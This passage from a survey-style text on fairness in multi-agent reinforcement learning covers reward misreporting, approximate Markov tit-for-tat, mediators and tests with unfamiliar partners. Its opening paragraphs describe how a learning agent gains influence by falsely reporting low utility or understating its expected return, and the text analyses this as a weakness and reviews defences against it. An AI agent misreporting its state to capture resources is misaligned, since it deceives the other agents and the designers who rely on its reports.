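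Suppose three agents trained on the fair-efficient reward each have a utility of 0.3. If one falsely reports zero, the average appears to be 0.2, and the other two appear to be 50 per cent above it. Their reward then gives them an incentive to leave resources for the agent that misreported.

Under proportional fairness, an agent gains no influence by multiplying its rewards, because a change of units has no effect, but it can gain influence by understating its expected return. Suppose an agent has an expected return of 20 and an advantage of 2, so it contributes 2/20 = 0.1 to the fair gradient. If it hides 15 of its expected return and reports the advantage truthfully, it contributes 2/5 = 0.4, and its gains count four times as much in everyone's training.

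Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts avoid part of this problem because the transfers depend on states and actions. If all agents can observe these, they don't have to trust each other's reported rewards when a transfer is due. They still need to know enough about their own prospects to decide whether to sign.

### Cooperating only with cooperators

A fair agent can also protect itself by making its cooperation depend on its partner's behaviour. The classic example is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a robust language-model agent should similarly stop cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative.

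Copying a single move does not work in a Markov game, so Lerer and Peysakhovich developed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which works as follows:

1. During training, the agent learns a cooperative policy from the summed reward and a selfish policy from its own reward.
2. In the test game, it starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's actions with the action that the cooperative policy would choose.
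3. If they differ, it simulates how the game would continue after each action. The difference in the partner's average reward is an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating.
4. It adds up these gains. When the total passes a threshold, it uses the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation.

In the example game, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, but loses 2 in each later round of mutual defection compared with mutual cooperation. Ignoring discounting, one round of punishment is therefore enough to make defection unprofitable.

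Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in Coins and in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the other loses 2. They compared it with grim trigger, which becomes selfish forever after any action that differs from its cooperative policy. The last measure in the table is how much better off a partner is by always cooperating than by always acting selfishly.

| Game | Strategy | Return with its own type | Safety | Partner's benefit from cooperating |
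|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Coins | Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Coins | amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Coins | Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Pong | Always cooperative | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Pong | Always selfish | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Pong | amTFT | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Pong | Grim trigger | −7 | 0 | −18 |

In Coins, amTFT kept most of the benefit of mutual cooperation and lost much less to a selfish partner. It was the only strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. Grim trigger treated every difference in actions as defection. It failed because two learned cooperative policies can choose different but equally harmless actions. amTFT avoids this problem by using simulations to estimate what the partner gains.

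A new selfish learner paired with a fixed amTFT agent in Coins also learned to cooperate, and both earned more as a result. This is stronger evidence than the results against a fixed defector, because the learner could search for a way to cheat. The researchers could not repeat this test in Pong, where training was unstable.

amTFT still loses something to a persistent defector because it returns to cooperation after each punishment. It also needs to know the partner's reward function to estimate what the partner gained, so false information about rewards could mislead it. And Lerer and Peysakhovich designed it for two players. In a larger group, an agent that responds to one free rider by no longer cleaning the river also punishes everyone else.

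The method does not guarantee a fair division either. It assumes all cooperative policies divide the total the same way. If two agents have different ideas of a fair division, each may treat the other's behaviour as defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest a designer could train the cooperative policy on inequity-averse utilities instead of the sum, but their experiments used only the sum.

Another defence is to let agents choose their partners. As *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) explains, agents can then favour cooperative players and avoid defectors. Partner choice resembles the grouping of similarly cooperative agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment, except that the agents choose for themselves.

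### Mediators

Ivanov and colleagues use a mediator, which is a separate learning agent. Each of the other agents either acts for itself or commits to the mediator, which then chooses the agent's actions for a set number of steps, so an agent cannot commit and then secretly defect.

In the example game, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both commit, and defect for a player that commits alone. If the other player commits, a player earns 4 by committing and 2 by defecting. If the other player defects, it earns 2 either way. Committing is therefore never worse than acting alone, even for a selfish player.

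The experiments confirmed this in a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs. Without a mediator, agents cooperated less than 1 per cent of the time. With a mediator, they committed to it about 96 per cent of the time. The mediator cooperated about 98 per cent of the time when both agents had committed, and almost always defected when only one had.

A mediator that simply maximises its members' total is less effective in larger groups. Suppose three players each have one unit that they can keep or contribute, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the three. If two players commit to the mediator and it contributes for both, each gains 1/3, while the third player gains 4/3 by free riding. If all three commit, each gains only 1, so the third player has no reason to join.

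Ivanov and colleagues add two constraints to prevent this. Agents inside the coalition must do at least as well as they would outside, and agents outside must do no better than if they had joined. In the example, the mediator can satisfy the second constraint by contributing only 75 per cent of the time when two players commit. The free rider's expected gain is then 1, the same as if it had joined. The trained mediator learned a similar rate, 77 per cent.

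The table gives average rewards, with 0 for no contributions and 1 for full cooperation.

| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator without constraints | Mediator with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

The constraints made a large difference, but these one-step games have a known best outcome that is easy to find. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a mediator could learn to manage Cleanup. The method also needs access to every agent's observations and rewards during training, and it accounts for single agents leaving the coalition but not for groups leaving together. It is not designed to equalize returns. Each member should do at least as well as it would alone, but one member could still receive most of the gain.

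In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025) train a mediator to maximise the lowest return, but give it less control. It only chooses which agent leads at each stage, and the leader's action determines how the others respond. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower −2.

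Suppose two agents play four rounds. If the same selfish agent always leads, the follower ends with −8. If they take turns leading and both defect when they lead, each ends with 2. If they take turns and cooperate, each ends with 6. The mediator encourages cooperation by considering past rewards when it selects leaders, so an agent that leads selfishly may lose later turns as leader. This threat does not work in the last round, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer reward between agents at the end.

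With two and four self-interested agents, this method came close to the best possible minimum return in the Prisoner's Dilemma and reached it in a version of Chicken. It did better than a fixed leader, alternating leaders or a vote. In a resource-collection game, leaders could choose a resource that gave them 5 and a follower 1, or one that gave each of them 4. When every leader was tempted by an unequal resource, only the full method reliably led agents to choose the equal one. But the followers in these experiments always respond to the leader in a simple, predictable way, and the mediator must be able to move rewards between agents.

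### Tests with unfamiliar partners

An agent that does well with its training partners may have learned to rely on their habits. Hughes and colleagues make this criticism of agents trained on a group reward. But experiments with fairness rewards, including those by McKee and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, often use partners from the same training population. Xu and colleagues likewise compared groups in which all agents had the same κ. High returns in such groups do not measure how much a fair agent would lose to an unfamiliar selfish agent.

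Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games that includes Prisoner's Dilemmas and versions of Harvest, can be used to test whether selfish agents can exploit fair ones. According to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), its test scenarios place agents with unfamiliar background populations.

However, a high overall score in such a suite does not necessarily mean that an agent cooperates well. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a statistical model to infer the abilities of entries in a Melting Pot contest. The top-scoring entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require prosocial abilities, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. The study did not look specifically at fairness rewards. To measure exploitability, researchers would need to report results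 against selfish partners separately, including what those partners earned.
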